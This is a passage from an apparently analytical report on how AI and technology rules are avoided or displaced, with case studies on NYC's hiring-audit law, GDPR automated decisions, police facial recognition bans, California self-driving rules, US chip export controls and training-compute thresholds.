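It is hard to attribute the whole change to the law, because Earkick had changed its wording before. The company at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist, then began using therapy terms when users did, partly so that people searching for help would find the app. It dropped those terms again as states began to legislate. The timing suggests that Earkick was trying to avoid regulation, but the new label does not show whether the conversations changed or whether people in Illinois used the app more or less. Many people also discuss depression or anxiety with general chatbots that have never claimed to provide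 therapy, as they did before Illinois acted. A ban on offering therapy does not clearly cover those chatbots.

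## Audits and public records: rules limited by who acts or by human involvement

Some AI rules apply only when a machine decides with little human input, or only when a particular body, such as a city's police, uses the technology. Outsiders can rarely check whether either condition is met. A rejected job applicant cannot see how much a recruiter relied on a score, and a suspect may never learn which police force searched for his face. Most of the evidence comes from audits and records that agencies had to publish or hand over.

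### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor to test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how the tool treats applicants of each sex and ethnic group. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool after publishing a bad result.

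New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this under the city's rules only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

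The second test turns on how an employer weighs its own evidence. In this invented example, two employers use identical software:

| | Software's score | Interview | Work sample | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Employer B | 30% | 35% | 35% | No |

An applicant to both companies would notice no difference between them. Few employers write down such exact weights. If software discards 470 of 500 résumés and recruiters choose carefully among the other 30, the employer might say that people make the decision. A lawyer quoted in Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* thinks that such an employer has arguably relied on the software alone, at least for the 470 rejected applicants.

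### What researchers found on employers' websites

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in fall 2023 as a job-seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers that had openings in New York City at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

These figures cannot establish widespread violation of the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit that it prefers to hide. Because violation and lawful non-coverage look the same from outside, a researcher can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others should have. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance."

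When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Of the other three, two supplied an audit, and the third said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

A longer search, which took hundreds of hours, had similar results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits published by early November 2024. They covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap between these figures is not a violation rate, because some tracking software only stores and sorts applications, and some of the companies may not hire in the city.

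The published results suggest that some employers hide bad audits. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, and US regulators treat anything lower as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results.

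Those clients were evading the law, and they had a financial reason. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing a poor result could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

### Did employers move out of the law's scope?

The best evidence of avoidance comes from the people employers consulted. One auditor told Fleischer-Black that several clients put their audits aside after the city's final rules, issued in April 2023, changed a definition. The clients said their hiring involved enough human judgement to fall outside the law. Another consultant heard the same argument from other organizations.

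These employers had been preparing for an audit, so they had expected the law to cover them. The city then changed the law's scope, and their existing practice fell outside it. Nothing in the account suggests that they changed how they hired. This is therefore an original gap, which opened about three months before the law took effect.

Displacement would mean that an employer changed its process to avoid the rule, for instance by giving a score less weight. If the change were genuine, the tool would have less influence over who gets a job, which is arguably a good result. A change only on paper would resemble the token human reviewers that Yew and colleagues expect some firms to add under the EU's AI Act. An outsider could not tell a genuine change from one on paper.

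Some employers gave up AI hiring tools they were already using, a lawyer told Columbia News Service for *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. The law does not cover screening applicants by hand, so this is displacement, and it could either increase or reduce discrimination. Human recruiters may be more biased than the software they replace, and nobody has to audit them. Some of the lawyer's clients worried that they would now reach a less diverse set of candidates. Nobody has counted how many employers made this change, so a displacement ratio cannot be calculated.

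### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, and 75% of them never reached the department.

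Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. All of them had therefore acted as though the law applied to them. The 17 problems are evidence of poor compliance among such employers, but they cannot be used to estimate how many others had wrongly decided that the law did not cover them.

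The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists, so an employer that wrongly exempts itself still runs little risk of being caught.

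Wright and colleagues would change the scope condition to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could check whether a system meets this condition by looking at the software.

### "Solely automated" decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a similar condition. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organizations can still make such decisions when a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents, but they must then provide safeguards, usually including the chance to have a human reconsider the decision.

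The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole. A bank could have a clerk approve whatever its computer recommends and then argue that a person made the decision. European privacy regulators anticipated this. Their guidelines, revised in 2018, reject token review and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

Proving that a human review is token takes internal records, such as the time spent on each decision and how often reviewers overrule the computer, which outsiders usually don't have. A clerk who approves 500 recommendations in an hour spends about seven seconds on each, which is hard to defend as a real review. The override rate is weaker evidence, because a reviewer who never overrules the computer may be careless or may be working with an accurate system.

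Splitting a decision between two companies could also take it outside rules on automated decisions, an issue the EU's Court of Justice addressed in December 2023. A bank had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave that person a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

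Under the narrower reading, SCHUFA would have escaped Article 22 because it did not decide on the loan, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. Partly for this reason, the court read the article in light of its purpose, and so widened the article's coverage without new legislation.

The gap that the court closed had been there from the start, since credit agencies were selling scores to banks long before the GDPR. The court's phrase "draws strongly" is broader than "solely", but like New York's law, it still depends on how much weight a company gives a score. After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. A lender could change its written procedures to say that other factors matter more, and a regulator would need the lender's files to find out whether they do.

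### Police who ask another agency to search

Several US cities have barred their own police from using facial recognition, partly because errors have led officers to arrest innocent people. Because these bans depend on who uses the technology, a neighboring police force, a state agency or a shop can usually go on using it. The effect of a ban therefore depends partly on whether the city's police may use what these others find.

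Many cities' facial recognition bans left room from the beginning for police to use results from outside sources. *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (The Markup, 2021) examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get such results. Pittsburgh's ban expressly exempts databases and technology run by another government body. A council member pointed this out at the meeting where the ban passed, saying, "This does not stop facial recognition." In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief believed her officers could use results from other agencies and businesses, while a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union read the same text as forbidding both.

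In 2019, San Francisco became the first city to ban facial recognition. To cover outside help, its Administrative Code bars city departments from using information obtained from the technology as well as the technology itself. It exempts results that a department receives without asking, provided the department logs them. The current wording refers to technology on "City-issued" software or devices, which a lawyer might read as excluding other agencies' systems. The police department reads the ban more strictly and told officers in 2021 that results from outside the city were generally unlawful too.

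Two officers asked for such results anyway. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) reported four requests from 2020 and 2021, three to a regional intelligence center and one to the police in nearby Daly City. None produced a match. The first two requests came before the department held its first training on the ban in September 2020, 14 months after the rule took effect.

A later Washington Post investigation, which SFist (2024) summarizes, found at least five searches. One of the four requests involved two separate crimes, which may explain the difference. A police spokesman said the officers had acted without authorization and denied that the department did this routinely. He would not say whether it had disciplined them.

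The same investigation found more activity in Austin, Texas, which restricted facial recognition in 2020. According to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*, Austin police made 13 recorded requests to police in Leander, a suburb half an hour away with no such restriction. Officers emailed a Leander colleague who had access to Clearview AI, a search engine for faces, and he emailed back the results. Some searches led to arrests. The city said it had been unaware of the complaint and was investigating.

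Austin's rule also covers information from outside sources, with exceptions. Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) allows the technology in cases of imminent danger if the city manager approves and the public receives a full report. Requests made without that approval would be evasion, as San Francisco's requests were by the department's own account. Both cities' rules were already worded broadly enough to cover such requests, but the cities lacked supervision.

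Displacement is likely, because officers in Austin wrote to a colleague in another force specifically to get searches that they could not run themselves. But neither city's figures include outside requests from before its ban. If officers had always sent photographs to the regional center or to Leander, the requests continue an earlier practice and are not displacement.

Nobody knows how many searches the ban stopped officers from running, and this missing denominator matters even more. Suppose that all 13 of Austin's requests were displaced. If the ban stopped 500 searches, the displacement ratio would be 13 ÷ 500, or 0.026, and the ban would have worked very well. If it stopped only 20, the ratio would be 0.65.

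The numerator is also a minimum because few police departments keep records of facial recognition and most have no duty to report it, as Fortune (2025) reports. According to The Markup, Miami police wrote in arrest reports only that they had identified protesters through "investigative means", and some defense lawyers learned about the technology from journalists.

San Francisco's count also omits a less direct route. Police often send other agencies a bulletin with a suspect's photograph and ask whether anyone knows the person. In a 2020 gun case, the regional intelligence center answered such a bulletin with a name it had found through facial recognition. Its director told The Markup that the center runs a face search whenever it receives an identification request. San Francisco police said several officers had already recognized the suspect.

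The city's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, has alleged that officers use bulletins as unspoken requests for a search. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". A bulletin can have an innocent purpose. In a 2021 stabbing case, one of the two officers sent three, and a San Francisco officer eventually recognized the suspect. Comparing the number of bulletins before and after 2019, in San Francisco and in similar cities without a ban, would be a fair test of Boudin's claim.

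### A private camera network in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022, allowing officers to search for suspects in violent crimes. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that police had also been relying on Project NOLA, a nonprofit that runs a private camera network. More than 200 of its cameras compared passing faces with a watch list and sent alerts to officers' phones. The network had contributed to at least 34 arrests since early 2023, and the police had left most of them out of the reports they were required to give the city council.

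The police superintendent suspended the alerts in April 2025, while the Post was investigating, until she could be sure they complied with the law. Her caution was justified, because the city's rule governed police use of the technology no matter who owned the cameras. As in Austin, using a private or outside operator made the activity harder to see but did not clearly make it lawful.

The case for displacement is weaker here than in Austin. New Orleans police had no live face-scanning program for the ban to displace, and the alerts began after the city had loosened its rules. Cheaper and better software probably made live scanning attractive to a network that already had the cameras. The ban may still have influenced who ran the system, since the police might have openly bought one themselves if the law had allowed it.

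### Tracking people without their faces

Other software tracks people without using their faces. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) describes Track, a Veritone tool that follows a person through video by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. Track had 400 customers, including state and local agencies. Marketplace (2025) reports that at least a dozen states limit facial recognition and that some police forces turned to Track for this reason.

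A law that covers only the analysis of faces does not apply to a tool that analyzes jackets. This gap was in the wording from the start, but it became important only when software could identify people by their clothing. It is less clear how much police work has shifted to such tools because of the gap. Track is also useful where facial recognition is legal, because cameras often record a suspect from behind or from too far away to show a face. The figure of 400 customers does not separate agencies under a ban from agencies that never had one.

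Sales records from before and after the bans, in restricted cities and similar unrestricted ones, could settle much of this. Even if sales of tools that match clothing clearly rose only in the restricted cities, the change in harm would remain uncertain. These tools are less intrusive in one respect, because they don't supply a name, but they may confuse more people with one another.

Some lawmakers are moving towards wider definitions. A measure on the Austin council's agenda in February 2026 listed "biometric surveillance technology" separately from facial recognition, and included systems that analyze data to monitor people in public places (City of Austin, 2026). It would be much harder to argue that software like Track falls outside that wording.

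### Cars one level below California's rules

Rules on self-driving cars also depend on how much a human does. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver has to take over only when asked. California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3. They have required companies to get a permit before testing on public roads, report collisions, and disclose each year how often a human had to take control.

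In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the rules did not apply because an employee was monitoring each car. California disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber then moved its cars to Arizona, which had no comparable permit system.

Uber moved its test cars from California to Arizona right after California enforced its rule, which is a clear case of displacement. Uber's argument about human monitoring had failed, but the rule applied only within California, so the company could avoid it by leaving. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A similar crash could have happened in California, though, because Uber had obtained a permit there in 2017.

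Tesla has stayed below the boundary much longer. In 2020 it told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the feature it sells as "Full Self-Driving" was a Level 2 system, because the driver remains responsible. Tesla has reported only 562 miles of autonomous testing in the state since 2016, and none after 2019. Its customers have driven far more miles with the feature on, but the state's reports on human takeovers do not include them.

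Most of this gap existed from the start. Tesla was selling Level 2 driver assistance by 2015, and the state's rules already left such systems out. The software has since learned to handle traffic lights and city streets, so the rules now leave out driving that looks much more like what they were written to cover. Tesla may prefer Level 2 partly to avoid reporting, but it also has other reasons. For example, a manufacturer is more exposed to blame for a crash when the driver is allowed to look away.

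Tesla's taxi services allow a rough comparison between states. In summer 2025 the company started carrying passengers in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it lacked the permits for that, it put a person behind the wheel, called the system Level 2 and operated under an ordinary charter license. California's permit rule seems to have led Tesla to use drivers there. The service may well have been safer with a driver, but the rule didn't cover it, so its rides were left out of the state's autonomous-vehicle records.

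A federal order has filled part of the gap since 2021 by requiring manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was running shortly before impact. The regulator dropped some of the less serious Level 2 crashes from the requirement in 2025. The order doesn't require manufacturers to report how far people drive with these systems or how often drivers step in to prevent a crash, so nobody can tell from the reports whether a mile at Level 2 is more or less dangerous than a mile under California's stricter rules.

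## Technical and trade data: limits on compute, chips and named models

The public record is better for AI chips than for hiring software or driver-assistance systems. Manufacturers publish the specifications that export rules refer to and report their sales to investors, so anyone can check how close a chip comes to a legal limit and estimate roughly how well it sold.

### The A800, a chip made to fit a rule

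In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a license if it met two conditions. Its processing performance had to be 4,800 or more, and, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. That speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once.

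Processing performance is

P = T × b

where T is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so P is 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the limit. On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting speeds for shorter or longer numbers.

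The A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. Nvidia's replacement for Chinese customers, the A800, exchanged data at 400, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The policy analyst Gregory Allen testified to Congress that Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on A100 chips, which slowed their connections but left their processing power intact. Nvidia later sold the H800, a similar version of its more powerful H100.

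Nvidia's A800 chip is some of the clearest evidence of displacement for any AI rule. Nvidia had no engineering reason to slow down a working chip, and it described the A800 as an alternative for customers in China. Reuters also found a Chinese server maker offering the A800 in a product it had previously promoted with the A100.

Switching to the A800, a chip the rule did not cover, cost Nvidia very little, even though firms should in theory be slow to get around rules on hardware. Nvidia builds spare capacity into its chips to cope with manufacturing defects, and it can disable parts of a finished chip. It said the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, around the time the rule came out. A study that used sales after October 2022 as its "before" period would have missed the switch.

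The rule was also easier to avoid because it covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one feature. Former officials told Allen that the government knew by December 2022 that the A800 and H800 were undermining its policy, but it did not change the rule until October 2023.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the earlier test of connection speed with one of performance density, which is a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimeters. The Bureau wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

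A data center chip now needed a full license if its processing performance was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Exporters could use a faster procedure, notifying the government 25 days ahead, for chips in two lower bands:

- performance from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- performance of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

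According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Bureau decided against lowering the performance limit to 1,600 because that would also have caught old data center chips and ordinary gaming chips. For the same reason, the rule exempts chips below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers. A manufacturer cannot qualify for this exemption just by changing its advertising, because the Bureau also considers whether the chip has features that only data centers need. It also cannot avoid the rule by splitting one powerful chip into several weak ones on a single circuit board, because the rule counts the whole board.

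Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its density as 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 therefore fell outside both lower bands and needed no license.

| Chip | Processing performance | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | License needed under the 2022 limits? | License needed under the 2023 limits? |
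|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Once the rules no longer covered connection speed, Nvidia restored it to the H100's level. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

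The research firm Rhodium Group saw the 2023 rule as a warning to chip makers not to bother designing for China, and its *All In* (2023) predicted that "the rules will catch up" with any new design. Nvidia designed for China anyway, presumably because a year or more of sales would pay for the work.

Buyers lost much more performance in the second redesign than in the first. An A800 kept all of the A100's processing performance, while an H20 had about 15% of the H100's. This fits the prediction that activity becomes harder to move as the remaining substitutes get worse.

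For some purposes, however, the H20 family was hardly worse. SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the new chips would run language models more than 20% faster than the H100. How fast a model generates text depends heavily on how fast the chip can read from memory, which the 2023 limits did not cover. The Bureau had focused mainly on training. The H20 became more valuable as developers began to use more computation to run models, a change unrelated to the rule.

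### How much of the trade moved?

China once provided as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data center revenue. In February 2024, after the new limits, Nvidia put the share in the mid-single digits, Fortune (2024) reported. Sales recovered as the H20 became available. Nvidia (2025) reported selling $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, about 12% of its data center revenue.

These figures give a very rough displacement ratio. Nvidia's data center revenue that quarter, excluding the H20, was $34.5 billion. If China had still made up a quarter of the total, it would have bought $11.5 billion of chips. The H20 replaced $4.6 billion of that, so the ratio is 4.6 ÷ 11.5, or 0.4.

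Several things could make this estimate wrong. A quarter was the highest share Nvidia had mentioned, and a lower share would raise the ratio. Some customers may have bought early because they expected a ban, which would also inflate the ratio. The estimate leaves out chips that companies elsewhere bought and then rented to Chinese customers.

The ratio would be lower if measured by processing performance. *The H20 Problem*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favored tighter controls, counted more than 1.3 million H20s awaiting export, worth over $16 billion, or about $12,000 per chip. Together they had the processing performance of about 195,000 H100s. An H100 would have to cost about $82,000 to provide as little processing performance per dollar, and it cost far less. The ratio depends on whether it is measured in chips, dollars or operations per second, and a government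 worried about training should prefer operations per second.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, so Nvidia could not sell a nearly identical chip under another name. Nvidia still designed another chip for China, the B30A, but President Trump declined to allow its sale.

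The policy reversed in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same main processor as the H100 and more memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The government chose those limits to admit the H200 and a rival chip from AMD, so the fact that an existing chip falls below them is not evidence that its maker was avoiding the rule.

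By late 2026 the Chinese government was restricting the trade in US AI chips more than the US government. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explanation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had limited imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Chinese purchases of US chips now depend on both governments' rules, so if Chinese companies buy more chips from Huawei, either government's rules could be the cause.

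### Company lists, affiliates and rented chips

Export rules also limit who may buy. The US government keeps a list of companies that need a license for US technology, and in October 2023 it added two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, with their subsidiaries. A list of names leaves out any company that the government has not identified or that someone sets up later. A 2025 rule extended the restrictions to affiliates of some listed companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) soon suspended it until November 9, 2026.

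For advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already chosen a broader test. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer is located. CSET notes that the Bureau had never used headquarters this way before. The Bureau acted after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It still had to remind exporters of the requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

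The 2022 and 2023 rules covered sales of chips but not rentals, so a customer in Beijing could still pay a foreign company to run computations on chips in Malaysia. CSET pointed out the gap in 2023. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International filled data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

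At least some of that business is probably displacement, because its customers could not legally buy the chips. But companies that can buy chips also rent computing power, so part of the increase would have happened anyway. Comparing Chinese companies' foreign rentals with those of similar companies in India or Japan, before and after October 2022, would help show how much of the increase is displacement.

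The gap stayed open for three years partly because the Bureau's powers were uncertain. The Bureau controls exports of goods, and Gibson Dunn, in *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors*, doubted how far it could use those powers to restrict a service. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would expressly give the Bureau that power. The Treasury secretary also accused the Commerce Department of delay.

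In November 2026 the government regulated the chips' intended use instead. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters anywhere to get a license if they know that a data center will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, with an exception for US companies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

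Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing performance of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100 or H200 chips at 15,824 each. The drafters anticipated two ways around this threshold, so the rule adds together data centers that share work over a network and covers a data center that starts serving Chinese customers only after it has received its chips.

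### Thresholds for training compute

Laws on AI models count total operations in training instead of operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed performs 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in just under ten months.

| Rule | Training compute | Revenue condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
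| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Under the state laws, a company generally has to meet both the compute and revenue thresholds before it must publish a safety framework. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very powerful model and escape that duty. The AI Act has no revenue condition, and it only presumes that models above its compute threshold pose systemic risk. The European Commission can decide that a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations is capable enough to pose systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

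The effectiveness of a compute threshold depends on the rules for counting compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that the US order left it unclear whether the count included fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of carefully chosen examples. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and California's law expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

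### Why the measure is getting weaker

Compute was a good proxy when developers used nearly all of it in one stage of training. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Its analysis, written with staff from Google DeepMind, describes several changes since then. Google has an interest in how governments set these thresholds, but most of the examples in the analysis come from other companies' published work.

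Fine-tuning now adds far more ability per unit of compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in reasoning and used more compute to answer each question. The score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and on the hardest level of a mathematics test from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as the first stage of training. OpenAI has not confirmed that figure or that it built o1 from GPT-4o.

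Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns more from each operation than it would on its own, but rules often count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's measured ability with about 3% of the compute.

Developers can also have one model write training material for another. Microsoft trained phi-4 on text that GPT-4o produced, and Epoch AI estimates that generating such material took about a quarter of phi-4's first-stage compute budget. The AI Act counts this compute, while the US order did not. Neither counts the compute used for reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

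A model can do better by computing for longer each time someone uses it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per use can usually make up for about 100 times less computation in training. A training threshold cannot capture this because the user or operator chooses how much computation to use after training. Tools such as web search and programming environments also add abilities without any training.

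### Better ways to count

Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the compute count for each technique. They recommend including fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a general improvement of about 2% at around 14.4%. For distillation and similar methods, they would allow for up to a tenfold saving in compute. They would also adjust for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, since this can save 20% to 76% of the compute. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed for this purpose.

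In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) prefer to count everything a developer spent on a project, including teacher models, synthetic data and abandoned training runs. They criticize guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving out abandoned runs. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported a cost of less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues say this figure omitted the cost of a stronger model that served as DeepSeek-V3's teacher.

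They make two exceptions. First, developers need not count open models and data they got free from others, because reliable records are often unavailable and anyone else could use the same material. A developer's own recent open releases would still count, so that it could not publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the earlier work. Second, work that only reduces risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, would be exempt if the developer could justify the exemption to an auditor.

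A hypothetical example shows how much the method matters. A developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a teacher model, 1 × 10^24 to generate the teacher's answers and 3 × 10^24 to train a student model. In a second version of the example, the teacher is another company's open model.

| What the regulator counts | Developer's own teacher | Another company's open teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
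| Everything the developer spent (Casper and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
| The student's training, multiplied by 10 (Pistillo and Villalobos' maximum) | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |

The AI Act's threshold is 1 × 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. Full accounting puts the student model above it only if the developer also trained the teacher model. The multiplier puts the student above it regardless of who trained the teacher. This better reflects the student's real ability, but the multiplier would also catch many harmless small models that developers distill to save money.

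Casper and colleagues also propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger a rule. A developer can lower its compute by paying people to write training material, but that raises its costs. California's vetoed SB 1047, by contrast, would have covered a new model only if it exceeded both a cost and a compute threshold.

### Who answers for a modified model?

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 1 × 10^25 FLOP.

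The EU's one-third rule exempts thousands of small businesses that make minor changes, but it may miss some important changes. In Epoch AI's comparison, the extra training behind o1 probably used less than 10% of the original compute. The extra training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. A company that made either change to someone else's model would fall below the EU's threshold. The 15% test that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for the US order would count R1-Zero's extra training but not o1's.

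The original provider keeps its own duties, so the law still partly covers the model. But the provider may not know about the change, particularly if anyone can download the model.

### Do models cluster below the line?

If developers were limiting training to avoid the rules, an unusually large number of models should appear just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The H20's position 1.3% below a limit is easy to see because Nvidia publishes the chip's specifications, but most leading AI developers do not publish their training compute. Researchers estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training.

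Those estimates are too imprecise to reveal a narrow cluster. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that really used 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP could appear anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9 × 10^25, so a real cluster would spread across both sides of the threshold. Epoch AI's analysis of compute rules reports no test for clustering.

Its database offers some evidence on whether developers stopped at the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos used it in December 2024 and found about 20 models above 10^25 and none above 10^26. Many developers were clearly willing to exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold, but the AI Act's duties for these models did not begin until August 2025, so developers had little reason to stay below it. The absence of models above 10^26 doesn't show avoidance either, since few companies could then afford so much computation.

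Drift explains much of the recent progress below the thresholds. Developers distill models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run, as Meta did when it trained the smaller Llama 4 models with a larger one. They invest in reasoning because it gives better results. Both practices would make sense even if no country had a compute threshold, and researchers were distilling models years before anyone proposed one.

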